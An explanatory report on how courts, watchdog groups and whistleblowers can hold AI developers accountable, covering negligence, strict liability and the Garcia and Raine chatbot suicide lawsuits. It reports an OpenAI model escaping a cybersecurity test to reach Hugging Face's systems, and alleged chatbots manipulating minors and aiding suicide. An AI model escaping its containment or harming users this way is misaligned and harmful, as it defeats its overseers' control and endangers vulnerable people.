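# Duties of care, watchdog groups and whistleblowers as mechanisms for AI accountability

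## How courts, outside groups and insiders can hold an AI developer to account

AI developers train artificial intelligence models and offer them to the public or to other businesses. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose models. Three mechanisms, all much older than AI, can hold an AI developer to account for harm or broken promises. A court can find that the company owed somebody a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm others, and order it to pay damages for breaching that duty. A watchdog group, independent of developers and government, can monitor the company and publicise its findings, report them or take them to court. A whistleblower, a current or former insider, can report wrongdoing or danger to a manager, an authority or the public.

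Accountability has a fairly exact meaning in the study of government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, described it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain its conduct to the forum, the forum can question the actor and judge the answer, and the actor may face consequences if the judgement is bad. Bovens was writing about European Union bodies, but the definition fits companies well enough. Transparency alone does not meet it. A developer that posts a long safety document on its website has not accounted to anyone until a particular body can examine the document and respond. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot order anything but can prompt a parliament to act.

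*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies much the same test to AI systems themselves and concludes that too many fail it, because people can neither question nor sanction them. A company is easier to hold to account because its staff can testify and it can face financial penalties.

Of the three mechanisms, only a court meets the full definition of an accountability forum. Judges can compel answers, decide who was in the wrong and order payment. But a court can act only when an injured claimant brings a case, and it then needs evidence. A watchdog group can start at any time but cannot force a developer to do anything, so it needs something public to check, such as a company's safety framework (the document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what safeguards it will apply). Bovens doubted whether interest groups are full accountability forums, since they often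 lack the power to judge and sanction. A whistleblower supplies information to a forum rather than acting as one. She needs a recipient who can act on the information and a law that stops her employer from punishing her.

### What developers know and others do not

Each of these mechanisms is harder to use because the developer holds most of the facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that some governance frameworks include whistleblower protection because much of AI development happens out of public view. Outsiders know least about the models that a company uses in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators have no independent way to learn which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. A legal power to demand code or training data is of little use if the regulator does not know that the law covers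 the company.

In American civil cases, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, reviewed disputes over AI and other automated systems and found that claimants repeatedly faced the same circular problem. A claimant must show why she needs access to the system before the company has to hand over information about it, but she needs that information to show why. The researchers call the result the "privatization of proof". The company holds the model, training data, documentation and user logs, and it has most of the experts, computing power and infrastructure needed to test the system. It may also have updated or retired the model by the time anyone asks to examine it.

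Courts declined to order disclosure of TrueAllele's source code in 21 of 24 proceedings where the parties fought over access to it. The program calculates how likely it is that a DNA sample matches a suspect. Disputes over forensic DNA evidence differ from a lawsuit over a chatbot, so the count suggests that courts might also refuse access in chatbot cases, but it is weak evidence of how often they would.

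In one exception, *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court allowed the defence access to the code. The defence had pointed to FST, a different program that used the same method. An audit of FST's code had found a design choice, not apparent from its documentation, that researchers later showed could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The auditors could read that code only because a judge in an earlier case had ordered its release, and that disclosure helped the defence win access in *Pickett*.

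Insiders have access to information that outsiders lack. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from an advocacy group that supports AI insiders, argue that employees are much better placed than any regulator to detect risks in such a fast-moving field. They cite research from other industries in which whistleblowers exposed 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. But AI risk is harder for whistleblowers to identify than fraud. An accountant who finds false invoices knows something is wrong, whereas two engineers can look at the same worrying test result and disagree about what it means.

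### What a claimant has to prove

Most lawsuits over carelessness rest on negligence, a civil wrong with four elements. LibreTexts' *Negligence*, a college textbook, illustrates them with a road accident. Kevin has ignored his car's faulty brakes for years because he is short of money. He fails to stop at an intersection and hits an ambulance carrying Sarah, who dies of injuries from the collision.

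- **Duty of care.** Kevin owed Sarah reasonable care, as every driver owes it to other people on the road.
- **Breach.** He fell short of what a reasonable driver would have done. For skilled work the comparison is with a reasonable professional, as VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts* points out.
- **Causation.** His failure led to her death, both in fact and closely enough for the law to count it. Since Sarah was already in an ambulance, this is where Kevin's lawyer would probably fight. Had she died of her first injuries, his brakes would have been beside the point.
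- **Damages.** She suffered a loss that the law recognises. If the ambulance had swerved and missed, Kevin would have been just as careless and nobody would have had a negligence claim.

The claimant has to establish all four. Foreseeability bears on each of them, since courts do not usually award damages for an injury that the defendant could not have foreseen. If a mechanic had written to Kevin a month earlier to tell him that the brakes were about to fail, that letter would be the most valuable evidence in the case, because it would show that he could have foreseen the injury.

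### Court-made law, statutes and who may enforce them

Judges developed those four elements case by case, without legislation, so negligence law already applies to new technologies. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) stress that everyone, including AI developers, has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. The law is uncertain, however, because each of the fifty states has its own version, new rules emerge only when somebody litigates, and the parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before any judgment.

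A statute, a law passed by a legislature, can set out in advance what a company must do. It can also change or replace court-made rules, as Congress did for civilian nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. If a company breaks a statute that exists to prevent the harm that then occurs, courts often treat the breach as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. Compliance counts in the company's favour but does not normally rule out a finding of negligence, unless the legislature has created a safe harbour, a rule that shields companies that meet stated conditions.

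Statutes can also let someone other than the injured person enforce the rules. In a negligence case, the injured person sues, has to prove her injury and collects the damages. A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, acts for the public. Depending on the statute, the attorney general may need to prove only that the company broke the rule, not that anyone was hurt, and typically seeks a financial penalty for the state or a court order to stop the conduct. Some statutes also contain a private right of action, which allows people or groups to sue under them directly. Where a statute has none, a watchdog group that spots a violation can do little more than report it to the attorney general, who may not act.

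Public enforcement matters most where negligence law is weak. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a victim of fraud may never learn that an AI system was involved. Damage to an election is hard to treat as an injury to one person. And a company cannot pay more in damages than it has, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against the very large harms that worry people most about frontier models.

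### Where an insider can take a concern

An employee who thinks her company's model is dangerous can raise the matter with a manager or through an internal reporting channel, go to an authority such as a regulator or an attorney general, or go public, usually through a journalist. The choice has legal consequences she may not discover until later. Ali (2026), in *Filling in the Gap*, a study of American whistleblower law, notes that many state statutes require her to tell a supervisor first while others require her to tell the government first, so an honest report to the wrong recipient can leave her unprotected.

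Going public is the riskiest of the three. International standards protect it when the danger is urgent or when persistent wrongdoing has gone unaddressed, but Ganz and Koch call such protection unprecedented in the United States. A 2016 federal act on trade secrets also gives no immunity for revealing one to a reporter. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the act covers only confidential disclosures to an official or a lawyer, made solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

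Employment at will is the default rule in every American state except Montana. An employer can dismiss an employee at any time, without notice, for any reason that is not illegal or for no reason. Defenders of the rule argue that employees can quit just as freely. A whistleblower's dismissal is therefore lawful unless a specific law forbids it, and no general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has instead protected particular groups, such as railway workers who report safety violations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, adds that employees of publicly traded companies may be protected if their concern involves securities fraud.

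State statutes fill some of the gap, but most protect only people who report conduct that is illegal or that they reasonably believe is illegal. Ali describes the case of Catherine Coward, a nurse on a psychiatric ward in Georgia. After a patient attempted suicide, management asked staff for statements, and Coward told her supervisor that severe understaffing had made the attempt possible. The hospital fired her. She lost her case under Georgia's whistleblower statute because no Georgia law made understaffing a crime.

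Many states also have a court-made exception for dismissals that offend "public policy", though Georgia does not, and judges elsewhere often read it narrowly. Todd Jarrell, a cable technician in West Virginia, reported that colleagues were sabotaging communication lines to earn overtime, which was a crime under a state statute. He alleged that someone had died in a medical emergency while the lines were down. His employer dismissed him within a year. In 2023 the state's highest court sided with the company because it found that the statute protected property and did not announce a substantial public policy. The court ruled this way even though West Virginia is among the few states that use the more generous version of the test.

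An AI researcher's position is closer to Coward's than to Jarrell's, since much of what worries safety staff breaks no law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, discuss a recent case in which an OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They argue it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body. A few states, including New York and Illinois, protect reports of a serious danger to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law, but Ali describes the states with such broad statutes as a small minority.

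### How one mechanism supplies another

An invented example shows how these mechanisms connect. Larkfield, a developer, sells an assistant that answers questions about medicines. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises not to release a model that fails its dosage test. In March an engineer writes a memo telling her manager that the new model has failed and that about one in fifty of its answers recommends a dangerous dose. Larkfield releases the model in April.

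The engineer sends the memo to the attorney general and, after months of silence, to a watchdog group. The group had already read Larkfield's promise but couldn't tell whether the company had kept it. Now it can compare the memo with the promise and file a complaint that Larkfield misled its customers. Meanwhile, a man who followed the assistant's advice ends up in hospital and sues. His lawyers know that the memo exists, so they can ask for it, and for the test results behind it, by date. This largely frees them from the trap that Cen and colleagues describe. At trial the memo, like the mechanic's letter to Kevin, makes it hard for Larkfield to argue that nobody could have foreseen a harmful dose.

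The lawsuit can also help the watchdog group by revealing test results, which give the group more to check. If the group's campaign leads a legislature to make it unlawful for a developer to break its own published framework, the next engineer who writes such a memo will be reporting a violation of law, which most whistleblower statutes require.

This route to accountability has weaknesses. The engineer took her biggest personal risk when she approached the watchdog group, the step that American law protects least. Larkfield's managers may also conclude that their real mistake was letting anyone write the memo. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that fear of liability can discourage companies from investigating or recording the dangers of their own models, because the record may later help a claimant. One remedy they suggest is a statute that requires developers to investigate and document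 those dangers.

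## Applying ordinary negligence law to frontier developers

Negligence law already covers frontier developers, and Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that courts should build on it. Tort law lets people sue over civil wrongs such as negligence and fraud, and he finds that ordinary negligence is the only part of it that clearly applies to AI developers today. Most legal scholars who write about AI would rather replace negligence with a stricter standard. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better than the alternatives, provided that courts expand it in a couple of ways, but he doubts that any kind of lawsuit can control the worst risks.

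The main attraction of negligence law is its breadth. A developer owes reasonable care to anyone its conduct might foreseeably injure, including people who have never used its models. In the classic statement of this duty, from the 1932 British case *Donoghue v. Stevenson*, the judge wrote that we must take care not to injure our neighbours, meaning anyone so closely affected by what we do that we ought to have them in mind while doing it.

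The duty also applies however the harm comes about. A thief might steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because the developer stored them carelessly. The developer might also publish the weights, or lose control of a model it is running internally. Products liability, the law on defective goods, covers only goods that a business sells or distributes, so it would miss many of these cases. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI was running internally reached Hugging Face's systems, and Ramakrishnan cites the incident as one that negligence can cover but products liability cannot.

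*Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) also favors negligence, but because it puts the people who build AI systems under scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act sorts models partly by the computing power used to train them, and products liability looks for unsafe features. Choi argues that both approaches let engineers dissociate themselves from the harm. In a negligence case, the court examines how carefully people designed, tested, deployed and maintained the system. It would also judge people by their role. Choi suggests comparing someone who trains models with a person who has a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who cleans training data with a high-school or college graduate. Employers normally share liability for what their employees do at work, though Choi warns that a developer might try to escape this by outsourcing to contractors.

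Negligence law's focus on conduct fits the way developers make models. They find a model's weights through an automated process of trial and error rather than designing them one by one. In a California product liability case, jurors may have to weigh the cost of "an alternative design". That question is confusing if the complaint is that the company skipped a test, or that its staff never looked at the accounts its monitoring software had flagged.

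### How much care is enough

California's standard instruction on negligence tells jurors to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Lawyers often make the question more exact with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. Let B be the burden of taking a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

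B < P × L

If the precaution would lower the risk without removing it, P is the amount by which the probability falls.

Suppose a developer could spend $2 million on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $5 billion loss from 0.2% to 0.1%. The safeguard would prevent $5 million of expected harm (0.001 × $5 billion). This is more than it costs, so leaving it out is negligent. If it cost $6 million, the developer could leave it out without breaching its duty, even if the loss then occurred.

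The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. There is no long record of AI disasters that would let anyone tell a risk of 0.2% from one of 0.02%. If the safeguard only cut the risk from 0.02% to 0.01%, it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm, and the developer could lawfully skip it. B is also hard to estimate because it includes more than the developer's own expenses. A safeguard that stops a model from answering useful medical questions also burdens patients, and a court should count that burden.

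### Foreseeability and misuse

Models often surprise their developers, so a developer might argue that it could not have foreseen the harm. Choi thinks this is usually a poor defence, because the developer needs to have foreseen only the general nature of the harm, not the precise way it came about. He is also unconvinced that the model is an independent actor whose behaviour breaks the causal link between the developer and the injury, because releasing a volatile system without proper controls is the developer's own act. He thinks the developer has a better argument when someone else has retrained the model and it now behaves very differently.

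Developers' own publications make the defence even harder. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one of them had reached that point. If somebody used such a model in an attack, those reports would be evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger, like the mechanic's letter to Kevin about his brakes.

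Ramakrishnan adds that a developer who told a jury that nobody knew how to make its model safe would invite punitive damages, which courts award to punish reckless conduct. He found no AI developer that had defended its model's dangerous behaviour as impossible to predict or prevent. The developers all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. But these are early cases, many about chatbots and suicide, and a developer might still try that defence after a more unusual failure.

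Misuse is a harder problem because American courts do not generally require anyone to stop other people from doing wrong. Car dealers have no duty to check that their customers hold valid driving licences. Courts do make exceptions, for instance where the defendant added to the danger, and in 2008 Florida's highest court ruled that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill.

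A frontier model can resemble either, depending on what it can do and who has access to it. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. He doubts that the developer should be liable for that theft, but he rejects the view, which he attributes to some in the industry, that developers should never be liable for misuse. He leaves courts to draw the line, and suggests that they may need to dismiss many misuse claims early. So the law is least settled for the misuse that could do the most damage, such as building a weapon or attacking a power grid.

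### Harm to finances and feelings

The general duty protects people against bodily injury and damage to their property. Courts mostly reject claims for lost money alone, partly because such losses can spread without limit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate audit report, and a lender that relied on it lost money. New York's highest court held that the lender could not recover for negligence, because it had no contract or other special relationship with the accountants. Courts also limit claims for emotional distress alone to narrow circumstances, such as when a parent sees her child killed.

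These limits matter more once models deal with people directly. A model working as a sales agent might cheat a customer, or a chatbot might talk to a child in a sexual way and leave the child severely distressed. If a person did either, the victim could sue that person for an intentional wrong. But a model is not a legal person, and the developer did not intend the harm. Even if the developer was careless, it had no duty to protect the victim from that kind of loss, which leaves what Ramakrishnan calls a "remedial black hole".

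He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them. He keeps the duty narrow because a general duty to avoid causing distress might let people sue OpenAI for retiring GPT-4o, whose withdrawal left some users grieving. A general duty not to enable fraud would also cover a programming teacher whose pupil later turned to crime.

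One of Ramakrishnan's grounds for the new duty is that developers have promised governments that they will guard against dangerous behaviour by their models, and governments may have held back from regulating partly because of those promises. He also relies on a 2023 case in which New York's highest court let a claim proceed against an investment bank that knew or should have known that its employee, who had defrauded an outsider, was likely to commit fraud. He argues that a developer is closer to the wrongdoing than the bank was, because it made the agent. The precedent gives him some support, but it is limited because the case comes from one state, concerns a human employee with a history of misconduct, and drew a dissent on the ground that the loss was purely economic.

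Some scholars would fill the gap with vicarious liability, which would treat the model like an employee and hold the developer liable for the model's wrongs. Ramakrishnan objects that this approach judges the model's conduct when it should judge the developer's. For example, a model might say that a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If it made the answer up, a court could find the model negligent. If it took the answer from a bad database that the developer had supplied, the model arguably behaved reasonably, and the developer might escape liability even though its carelessness caused the poisoning.

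Even without theft or fraud, a model can cause a company to lose money. If it repeatedly enters the company's database without damaging anything, the company may spend a lot on investigating and protecting itself. A person who did this might break federal hacking law, but tort law does not compensate the company for those costs. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore be unable to recover anything in tort if its only loss was the cost of its investigation.

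### Proving carelessness and causation

Ramakrishnan's other reform would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model encourages a child to commit suicide, he thinks the jury should be free to conclude from that fact alone that the developer was careless. The claimant would not need an expert to explain what was wrong with the testing. Courts already do something similar under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which covers accidents of a kind that ordinarily happen through negligence. In a stronger version of his rule, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

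One reason for the change is a shortage of willing experts. Many people at the leading independent testing organisations used to work for frontier developers, some probably still own shares in them, and the organisations need the developers' cooperation to test their models. Ramakrishnan admits that claimants who can win without examining a company's conduct have less reason to expose it, and that exposure can deter companies more than damages do. He answers that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation just because the public would benefit from it. Lawyers would also keep looking for evidence of recklessness, since it can bring punitive damages.

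The claimant must then show that the carelessness caused her injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, she must prove not only that the model hurt her but also that the test would have changed the outcome, for example because the developer would have seen the result and held the model back. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for AI, argues that the opacity of AI models will often make this very difficult to prove.

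The $2 million safeguard would have halved the risk, so after a disaster there is a 50% chance that it would have prevented the harm. A claimant has to show that this chance was more than 50%. On a strict reading she loses, even though the developer clearly failed the cost-benefit test. The same would be true of any safeguard that removes half the risk or less.

Courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court ruled that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain learned that a crewman had gone overboard, last seen more than five hours earlier, and chose not to search for him. Nobody could show that a search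 would have saved the man, but the court still ordered full damages.

Ramakrishnan expects judges to treat AI cases the same way. But judges tend to be generous about causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a document like the Larkfield engineer's memo still greatly helps a claimant.

### Whether industry custom sets the standard

A developer will often defend itself by showing that it did what its competitors did. In ordinary negligence law this helps but does not decide the case, because a whole industry can be too lax. Learned Hand also decided the best-known case on this point, in 1932. Tugboats without working radios had missed the weather forecast and lost their barges in a storm. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court still held the owners responsible.

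Choi explains that falling short of a useful published standard can also help show that a developer was unreasonable, and that meeting one is persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. A reasonable developer does not have to adopt the latest research before it is well established in practice.

Courts generally give doctors and lawyers more deference by holding them to customary care. They are liable only if they depart from an established practice of their profession, and they may follow a minority school of thought. Choi suggests that this standard may suit AI developers better, because their methods change quickly and they disagree about which are best. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, lists broad aims such as safety and fairness but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". It acknowledges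 that experts do not agree on how to measure these things reliably, so a juror could not use it to decide whether a week of testing was enough.

Customary care is a risky standard because only a handful of companies build frontier models, and they are racing each other. If all of them cut their testing time, the custom changes and the legal standard drops with it. Choi responds that experts would have to testify about what the custom is, which would make it public, and that courts could still hold developers liable for practices so bad that no expert is needed to condemn them. Neither safeguard would help much if every developer made the same subtle mistake.

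Ramakrishnan suggests a statute that would make the most careful company, rather than the typical one, the benchmark. A developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe would owe extra penalties, and its directors could be personally liable, if a concrete precaution might have prevented the catastrophe and at least one comparable developer was already using it. Each developer would therefore have a reason to watch its rivals' safety practices.

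### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever carries on an activity pays for the harm it causes, however careful they were. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting.

The argument for extending it to AI rests on a limit of negligence law. Courts usually ask whether someone took enough precautions, and seldom whether they should have done the activity at all. A lorry driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier exposes more pedestrians to danger, yet hardly any judge would let a jury find the detour negligent. Weil argues that the same problem arises with frontier AI, because some failures will come from behaviour that developers cannot predict or prevent with current science. If no reasonable precaution existed, the developer was not negligent and the victims bear the loss.

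Strict liability would also spare claimants from proving what went on inside the company. Choi's economic reasoning is that if developers know better than anyone how to reduce the harm, they must either use that knowledge or pay for the harm. If they do not know how, strict liability merely penalises them for releasing the model. He accepts that people who think AI is not ready for public release have good reason to want that penalty. An English judge made the moral case in 1880, writing that if a dangerous machine does not make enough money to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it.

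Ramakrishnan's main objection is that developers would bear all the costs of their models while collecting only part of the benefits. Suppose people ask a model about the safe dose of a common medicine, most of them to avoid an overdose and a few to plan one. A developer that has to pay for every overdose, whatever precautions it took, has good reason to make the model refuse everybody. Weil answers that governments should subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI development directly. But a general grant would not change the developer's incentive to refuse the dosage question. Only a subsidy for each useful kind of answer would, and no government is likely to manage that.

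A narrower proposal would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan replies that the line is hard to draw. A model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself is clearly dangerous, but the case is less clear for one that only finds weaknesses in complicated code, because defenders need the same tool to repair their systems. Existing doctrine also offers little support for the proposal, since courts have generally declined to apply strict liability to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. Ramakrishnan's cybersecurity examples are persuasive, but the argument is weaker for pathogens, because far fewer people have a legitimate reason to design them.

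He also argues that courts can judge more than a developer's precautions. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. A court could likewise find that a developer should never have released a model. This answers Weil in principle, but jurors would have to be willing to condemn an entire product. Victims of a failure that nobody could have prevented would be more likely to be compensated under strict liability, as long as the developer could afford to pay.

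### Harm that no company could pay for

Often a developer could not pay for all the harm it caused. A developer with total assets of $1 billion cannot lose more than that, even if it causes a loss of $5 billion. The $2 million safeguard in the earlier example prevents $5 million of expected harm, but under strict liability it lowers this developer's expected bill only from $2 million (a 0.2% chance of losing $1 billion) to $1 million (a 0.1% chance). The safeguard would save the company half of what it costs, so a company that cared only about money would skip it.

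Negligence works somewhat better. A developer that installs the safeguard has met its duty and owes nothing if a disaster happens, so it saves the full $2 million, but that is only as much as the safeguard costs. If the company were slightly poorer, or feared that a jury might wrongly find against it, skipping the safeguard would again be cheaper.

Ramakrishnan gives a larger example, in which a developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion in harm. The developer can adopt one of three safety regimes or none. The table shows its total expected cost, which is the price of the regime plus the damages it can expect to pay, under strict liability and under two versions of negligence.

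| Safety regime | Price | Chance of harm | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require the advanced regime | Negligence, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $75 million |
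| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability the company does best with the basic regime, but under negligence it does best with the advanced regime if courts treat that as reasonable care, because the company then escapes liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence creates better incentives than strict liability when damages could bankrupt the company.

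The last column is less encouraging. Moving from the advanced to the comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm, so a court that followed the cost-benefit formula would require it. The company's cheapest choice would then be the basic regime again, so it would take less care than if the court had required only the advanced regime. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, but by his figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one.

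Liability can also make a developer more reckless after it has caused harm. If it cannot pay for the harm, it has little left to lose and may take bigger risks, hoping to earn enough before the court rules to stay in business. Ramakrishnan fears that a frontier developer in this position could race even faster towards superhuman AI.

### Why Ramakrishnan also wants regulation

A court can award damages only after somebody has been hurt. The usual reply is that the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful in advance. Ramakrishnan thinks this prospect may already be one reason much of the industry takes some risks seriously. The reply is reasonable for harms that a company can pay for, but much less reassuring for an engineered pandemic, where the deterrent is weak and money could not repair the damage.

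The same prospect can also discourage companies from looking for dangers, as van der Merwe and colleagues warned, and the threat of punitive damages for known risks makes this worse. Makers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods face a similar temptation, but their regulators can order tests, recalls or disclosure. Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse for frontier AI because developers employ so many of the leading experts, and society depends on them to discover the risks.

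Strict liability would not solve this. A developer can publish a model's weights or offer access through its own servers, where it can keep logs. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model he used. Publishing the weights, the riskier option, therefore brings less liability. A jury applying negligence law might at least hold that choice against the developer, whereas a court applying strict liability would not ask whether it was reasonable.

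Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could reduce the temptation by imposing extra damages on developers that fail to discover and disclose harm they have caused, or that do not hire independent auditors. Directors who had not hired such auditors could also be made personally liable after a catastrophe. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, and empower independent experts or officials to check that they do.

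This is a change from 2024, when he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now writes that such capabilities are emerging. He would still keep negligence as a backstop, since regulators may lack expertise or fall under the influence of the companies they oversee.

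## Lawsuits over deaths and injuries linked to chatbots

Families who blame a chatbot for a death have done more than anyone else to test whether AI developers owe the public a duty of care. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had killed himself, sued the company behind the app Character.AI. Dozens of suits have followed, most against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. As of early December 2026, it appears that no jury has returned a verdict in any of these suits and no appeals court has decided whether a chatbot's developer is liable for a death.

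The record so far consists mainly of complaints, which contain what claimants hope to prove, along with some early rulings and settlements. An early ruling usually decides a motion to dismiss, for which the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and considers whether they would amount to a valid claim. A claimant who gets past this stage can seek evidence but has not yet proved anything.

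### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets users talk with AI characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using it in 2023, shortly after he turned 14, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia alleged that his mental health then declined severely, and that Character Technologies had designed the app to manipulate users like him, with characters that posed as real people and even as lovers. She sued the company, its two founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology.

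Garcia argued that all of them owed a duty to the app's young users and breached it by offering the app to teenagers despite known dangers. On 21 May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal district judge in Florida, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's own lawyers described the harm as one that all four defendants "had a legal duty to prevent". But Conway did not find that anyone had been careless or that the app had caused the suicide. She also dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, as Futurism reported.

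Conway had to decide whether the app was a product, because strict liability for defective goods applies only to products, and courts have often refused to treat ideas and information as products. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expression within it.

That line is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is a defect whatever the characters say, but harder to apply to a chatbot that behaves like a lover, because it can do so only through words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. Claimants could say the same of almost any harmful conversation with a badly designed chatbot, so her reasoning helps them a great deal.

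### Free speech and Section 230

Character Technologies relied mainly on the First Amendment, which limits the power of American courts to award damages for speech. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed negligence and product liability claims over harmful speech in the media, including speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide. The company also argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbots' output.

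According to the Free Speech Center, Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbots' output was speech "at this stage". She thought the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. MLex reports that she left it to the company to argue, with evidence, that they should.

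Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, rightly finds it strange that the ruling lets a company defend its users' right to hear something that the judge has not yet accepted as speech. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls Judge Conway's analysis cursory and points out that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. But the older cases concerned works such as songs, films and games, whose human authors meant to express something, and nobody at Character Technologies wrote the messages that Setzer received. The main dispute is whether that difference should matter, and Conway postponed deciding it.

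A higher court might have resolved the question, but a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal at this point. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, on terms they did not disclose. A settlement is a contract that ends a case before the court decides who was right. It therefore sets no precedent, and the next family has to prove duty, breach and causation from the beginning. Conway's ruling may still persuade other judges, but it does not bind them because it came from a federal trial court.

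Another possible defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a person defamed in a Facebook post usually cannot sue Facebook. The rule fits chatbots poorly because the developer's own model generates the replies, though a developer can argue that these draw on the user's prompts and on text that other people wrote. Character Technologies did not use this defence in its motion to dismiss.

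The two defences are also hard to combine, because a developer that makes both may have to describe the same sentence as its own protected speech and as somebody else's content. Relying on the users' right to listen avoids this problem, since the developer does not have to say whose speech the sentence is.

### Why claimants plead product liability as well as negligence

Claimants focus on design partly to get past these defences. If they complain that an app had no age check, the court can rule for them without punishing anyone for publishing a particular sentence.

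Strict product liability also makes a case easier to prove, because the family has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, not what went on inside the company. The family may be able to prove much of what it has to show from the chat logs, which it often already has on the dead person's phone or computer.

In a petition attached to a Superior Court of California order, *Order Re* (2026), lawyers for seven of the people suing OpenAI listed the alleged defects: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, flattery that mirrors the user's emotions, constant encouragement to keep talking, and availability at any hour. The memory is plainly a design feature, but the flattery is closer to expression, so OpenAI can more easily argue that it is speech.

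A court may decide that a chatbot is not a product, in which case a product liability claim fails. A negligence claim does not depend on that classification, so claimants keep it as a second route to damages.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with their son, wrote a suicide note for him, and discouraged him from leaving something in view that might have alerted his family in time.

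The Raines say that OpenAI owed Adam, as a user, a duty of care and should have warned parents about dangers it knew of. Their most concrete allegation of breach is that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. This makes the burden of the precaution look small under Learned Hand's formula, though not zero, because a chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide may also cut off people who are looking for help.

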